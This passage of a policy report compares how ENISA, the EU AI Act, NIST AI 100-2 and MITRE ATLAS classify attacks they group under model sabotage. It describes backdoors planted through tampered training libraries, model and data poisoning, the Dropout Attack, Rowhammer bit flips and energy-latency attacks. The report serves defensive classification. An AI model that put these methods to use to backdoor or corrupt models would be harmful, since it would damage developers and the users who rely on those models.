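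In this scenario, attackers use the library to gain access, as in the attack on PyTorch's users, and need not harm the model. The note also advises service providers to prepare for model poisoning, but does not define it. It does not use the word "sabotage" or discuss physical attacks on AI hardware.

ENISA (2026) published its next annual edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, in September. It covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, including attacks on widely used software libraries and packages (Help Net Security, *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, 2026). According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, ENISA found that attackers increasingly use AI as a tool and also target it. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* adds that AI often played only a supporting role in the attacks ENISA observed.

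### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act mentions "sabotage" in an annex listing serious crimes for which the police may, under strict conditions, use live facial recognition in public places. Its rules on protecting AI systems use other terms.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

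Libraries, platforms and hardware are not on that list. "Model poisoning" in the Act means manipulating pre-trained components used in training, which is closer to ENISA's "Model backdoors" than to "Model poisoning" in the 2020 report. A training library is not a pre-trained component in the normal sense, because it is not itself trained. The article's general requirement could still cover malicious code in a library if the code changes what the system does. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it says providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account as appropriate. The requirement less clearly covers sabotage by an insider with legitimate access, who is arguably not an unauthorised third party.

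These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 55(1)(d) is the part of the Act closest to the hardware part of ENISA's entry. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The preamble mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling physical access. Unlike ENISA's 2023 framework, the article covers the model and its hardware together.

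The purpose is different, though. The dangers listed in the preamble include leaks, theft, unauthorised release and the removal of safety measures, which could put a powerful model into the wrong hands. Destroying a provider's servers would hurt the provider and its customers, but would not obviously create the kind of risk the article is meant to control. The text does protect physical infrastructure, so it may also cover destruction. It is unclear how much protection against a military drone would be "adequate".

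ENISA explained that this duty, set out in Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, and that it binds any provider offering such models in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The Commission's AI Office can investigate providers, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the market.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after ENISA published its list, but that timing is not evidence that "Model Sabotage" influenced either article. Article 55 covers only a few providers, so most machines that run AI fall outside it. NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, is more relevant to those machines. It requires important organisations, including cloud and data centre companies, to manage risks to their systems and the systems' physical surroundings, whether or not they host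 AI.

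## How do NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS classify the same acts?

NIST and MITRE both have categories for altering a model's parameters and for at least some attacks through libraries. Both only partly cover attacks that disable a platform, and neither has a category for destroying servers. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, deliberately left most attacks on infrastructure to general cybersecurity. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built ATLAS to catalogue the techniques attackers use against AI systems.

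### What NIST set out to classify

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy with a glossary, written by a team from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. Like ENISA's 2020 report, it is voluntary guidance meant to provide a common vocabulary.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning originated separately from ENISA's list, with a draft, NISTIR 8269, published in October 2019, fourteen months before the list. The body and glossary of the 2025 edition contain neither the word "sabotage" nor any mention of ENISA. The word is also absent from the headings of the previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024).

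NIST's web page for the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 lists no later edition. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error in the index of attack identifiers by Vassilev and colleagues, which it plans to correct in a future update.

NIST AI 100-2 covers a narrower subject than ENISA's report. It defines adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. That definition alone excludes much of what ENISA called "Model Sabotage", such as cutting the power to a data centre.

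### How NIST sorts attacks

ENISA started from the asset that could be harmed. NIST starts from the attacker and sorts each attack in five ways:

- the type of system, which is either predictive (for example, a model that labels images) or generative (a model that produces text, images or other content)
- the stage of learning, meaning whether the attacker strikes while the model is in training or after its deployment
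- the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, or, with generative systems, to get around the owner's restrictions on use
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to send the model queries
- the attacker's knowledge, from full knowledge of the model and its data ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"), with "gray-box" attacks in between

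One of NIST's examples is the Dropout Attack. Training software often uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one of them. An attacker who controls the randomness can make the finished model worse at recognising particular classes of images, without touching the training data. In NIST's scheme, this is a training-stage attack on a predictive system. Its goal is to violate integrity, and it requires control over the training code.

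ENISA would have started with the library that contains the dropout code, classified it under environment/tools and asked what could go wrong with it. This helps an organisation list what it could lose. NIST's approach is more useful for choosing a defence because it identifies what the attacker must control.

ENISA and NIST also used different criteria for what to include. ENISA listed failures that its experts thought possible. Vassilev and colleagues surveyed the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, in a field that had produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021. A threat that researchers have not studied can therefore appear in ENISA's list but not in NIST's.

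### Availability and integrity have different boundaries

NIST gives each goal an identifier. An availability breakdown (NISTAML.01) is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity violation (NISTAML.02) is deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker.

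NIST AI 100-2 uses the terms "availability" and "integrity", which look like ENISA's, but applies them differently to a model that gives wrong answers. It counts poisoning as an attack on availability if the model then does badly on almost everything, because nobody can use the model any more. If the attacker makes the model fail only on a few chosen inputs, NIST counts the poisoning as an attack on integrity.

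By that reasoning, the bit flips in the GPUHammer experiments were attacks on availability because they made the image models useless. In ENISA's terms, they caused a loss of integrity. A company that combines incident records based on the two schemes could therefore file the same attack under different properties.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine measurements of accuracy because performance drops so far. They called targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Sabotage that ruins a whole model is therefore easier to notice than sabotage that corrupts a small part of its behaviour. But people can notice the damage without finding its cause. Tian Keyu's former colleagues said that engineers at ByteDance could see that training was going wrong but could not reproduce the faults.

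### Attacks through libraries

The NIST category closest to the library part of "Model Sabotage" is a capability called "source code control", which means the attacker can modify the source code of a machine learning algorithm. NIST gives the random number generator and third-party libraries as examples, and notes that such libraries are often open source.

An attacker could use this capability for several kinds of poisoning, such as planting a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. NIST considers backdoors a particular risk when a developer pays a company with more computing power to train the model. The allegations about the optimiser at ByteDance, if true, also describe source code control.

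NIST lists source code control only for predictive systems. For generative systems, it lists four capabilities: control over training data, control over the model, control over documents or web pages that the model will read, and the ability to send queries. ByteDance's LlamaGen and Goku projects generated images and video, so read strictly, the list does not cover the alleged attack on their training code. NIST probably did not intend to exclude such attacks, since it says that many attacks on predictive systems, including model poisoning, also apply to generative ones.

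Supply chain attacks have their own identifier, NISTAML.05, but no one-sentence definition. Vassilev and colleagues explained that AI is software, so it inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, such as dependence on other people's code. AI also adds new dependencies, including outside data, models and plugins. NIST considers all these risks important but includes only attacks that exploit the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning.

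Under this limit, which ENISA's "Model Sabotage" does not have, NIST's taxonomy covers a library that quietly corrupts training but not one that steals login credentials, as the malicious PyTorch component could have done by copying login keys. Stealing credentials is a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, even if the victims are AI developers.

NIST may have narrowed its scope over time. The supply chain part of the 2024 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, had a section headed "Deserialization Vulnerability", which the 2025 edition does not have. Deserialisation turns a stored file back into something a program can use, and a malicious model file can run harmful code during that process. This is a conventional software flaw, so leaving it out fits the narrower scope, though NIST may have had another reason.

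Defending against corrupted training code is difficult. Program verification, which checks mathematically that code does what it should, works in fields such as cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues thought that developers might adapt it to machine learning, but training involves randomness, so two correct runs can give different results. They called designing models that can withstand supply chain poisoning a critical open problem. In 2021, ENISA suggested a security check on every component. This is still worth doing, but a reviewer may have trouble telling sabotage from normal variation.

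### Attacks on parameters

NIST AI 100-2 describes model poisoning as an attempt to modify a trained model directly and inject malicious functionality into it. The attack uses "model control", the attacker's ability to control the model's parameters. Readers often wrongly assume that ENISA's "Model Sabotage" refers to this kind of attack.

The category has three identifiers, depending on the goal and the route:

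- NISTAML.011, when the attack disrupts availability
- NISTAML.026, when it violates integrity
- NISTAML.051, when the poisoned model or component comes from a supplier

Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. A malicious participant can send updates that damage the shared model. Ruining the model for everyone usually requires controlling a large share of the participants, but planting a targeted error does not.

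NIST AI 100-2 is not fully consistent about when poisoning happens. Its glossary places poisoning in the training stage, but its main description of model poisoning refers to a model that is already trained. This difference affects how to classify an attacker who breaks into a company and overwrites the weights of a model in daily use. "Model poisoning" is the natural label because the attacker has model control and modifies a trained model, even though training ended long ago.

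A hardware attack that changes weights raises the same question. NIST mentions Rowhammer, the effect behind GPUHammer, only as a way to steal information about a model, citing research in which attackers used it to help reconstruct neural networks. NIST does not discuss flipping bits to make a model useless. Such an attack changes the model's parameters, so it fits NIST's model control in substance.

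### Platforms, hardware and physical damage

In NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platforms that run AI systems. They acknowledge that AI systems are vulnerable to such attacks, but place them "within the scope of traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". Their 2024 edition also excludes them.

The body of the 2025 edition does not discuss physical damage to hardware. Its section on "physically realizable attacks" covers attempts to fool a model with real-world objects, which leave the hardware intact. Researchers have put stickers on road signs to make a vision system misread them, and printed patterned glasses frames that mislead face recognition. ENISA used "physical" to describe the target, such as a server, while NIST uses it to describe the means of deceiving the model.

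NIST's closest category to an attack on machines is the energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014). The attacker sends inputs that force a model to do unusually heavy computation, which slows it down, uses far more electricity and heats the hardware. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries. The attack could temporarily disable a service, so it overlaps with ENISA's concern for availability, but it doesn't involve exploiting a library or breaking into a platform.

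### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders attack ordinary computer systems. Each technique belongs to one or more tactics, which are the attacker's immediate purposes, such as gaining access, keeping it or causing damage. Analysts can then describe an incident as a series of steps.

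MITRE revises ATLAS often. In the 2025 versions, four techniques came closest to the acts that people might call model sabotage:

- "AI Supply Chain Compromise" covers getting into a system through hardware, AI software, data or models that the victim obtains from others.
- "Manipulate AI Model" covers changing a model directly, for example by altering its weights or architecture or by hiding malware in it.
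- "Denial of AI Service" covers flooding a system with requests or sending inputs that waste its computing power.
- "Erode AI Model Integrity" covers using adversarial inputs to degrade a model's performance, so that people gradually lose confidence in it.

ATLAS's step-by-step approach solves a problem that ENISA's list left open, because an analyst can record how the attacker got in without deciding whether the whole incident was sabotage. In its ATLAS case study of the 2022 PyTorch incident, for example, MITRE recorded a supply chain compromise followed by data theft. If the same malicious component had corrupted models, only the steps after the compromise would differ.

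ATLAS also includes hardware, but as a route into a system, so it would cover a tampered chip from a supplier but not a drone strike on a data centre. Another technique, "Physical Environment Access", covers influencing a model through the places where it collects data, which resembles NIST's example of stickers on road signs.

NIST AI 100-2 cites ATLAS for several cases in which researchers evaded malware detectors and an email protection system, and for the poisoning of VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family. None of these cases involved sabotage of a library, platform or server. The evasion cases were demonstrations rather than criminal attacks, so an entry in ATLAS does not prove that anyone has used a technique to do harm.

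### Four acts compared

The table classifies four acts under the three schemes. The matches are an interpretation of the definitions and do not come from ENISA, NIST or MITRE. The ATLAS names and numbers are as of 2025.

| Act | ENISA entry (2020) | NIST class (2025) | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with a library so that a model's outputs get worse | "Model Sabotage" under "Nefarious activity/abuse"; also "Compromise of model frameworks" | Supply chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) if the library corrupts training; otherwise no clear class | "AI Supply Chain Compromise" (AML.T0010) |
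| Someone overwrites a model's parameters | "Model poisoning" if the attacker swaps the file; otherwise closest to "Misclassification based on adversarial examples" | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011 or NISTAML.026) | "Manipulate AI Model" (AML.T0018) |
| Someone disables the platform that serves a model | "Model Sabotage" under "Nefarious activity/abuse"; also "Sabotage" | None if the attacker breaks into the platform; energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014) if the attacker overloads the model with costly inputs | "Denial of AI Service" (AML.T0029) if the attacker uses requests or costly inputs; otherwise none |
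| Someone destroys the servers | "Model Sabotage" under "Physical attacks"; also "Sabotage" and "Infrastructure/system physical attacks" | None | None |

NIST and MITRE agree most clearly on how to classify overwritten parameters, which ENISA's "Model Sabotage" does not cover. Destroying servers fits three of ENISA's entries but nothing in the other two schemes. Translating "Model Sabotage" as "model poisoning" would therefore drop most of what ENISA described and add something that ENISA put elsewhere.

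The tampered library is the hardest act to classify. NIST's category fits if the library interferes with training. But developers also use libraries to run finished models, and a corrupted one could change the results without changing the weights, in which case the attacker would have poisoned neither the data nor the model. NIST's definitions of the two goals could still describe the harm, but its taxonomy has no specific class for the method.

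"Erode AI Model Integrity" is missing from the first row for a similar reason. MITRE described it in terms of adversarial inputs, although its name suggests any gradual loss of quality. An attack that uses a corrupted library doesn't need adversarial inputs.

### Does NIST's narrower scope leave a gap?

In NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities and write that defenders do best to consider everything an attacker could target, including software, networks and storage as well as data and models. A security team that used only NIST's taxonomy would miss several of these targets. The team would find detailed advice on adversarial images but nothing on the theft of an administrator's password, which might be an easier way to stop a model from working.

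The taxonomy should be used alongside the general standards that organisations already have for hosting and hardware. NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has families of controls for physical protection, supply chain risk and recovery after a disruption. Locks, backups and a second site protect a server in the same way whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system. Repeating this advice in every AI document would create the same kind of duplication that makes ENISA's list awkward to use.

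NIST has also started to connect the two fields. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including how to protect AI systems themselves. Both projects build on existing standards, which suggests NIST sees platform and hardware security as an extension of ordinary practice. But the need for them suggests the general standards were not specific enough.

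The reply is convincing for destroyed servers. Labelling their destruction an AI threat would not change how a company guards a building or restores a service, except that the company should back up its trained models along with its other data.

It is less convincing for attacks that start in ordinary hardware or software and change a model's behaviour. Error-correcting memory stopped GPUHammer, for example, but it slows machine learning, so an administrator who follows a general standard might reasonably leave it off. One who knew that a single flipped bit can make a model useless might decide differently, but neither NIST's taxonomy nor a general list of hardware controls necessarily includes that fact.

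Vassilev and colleagues wrote that securing AI systems will require combining methods from adversarial machine learning and secure software development. They also saw a need to find out whether some important security questions fall outside both fields.
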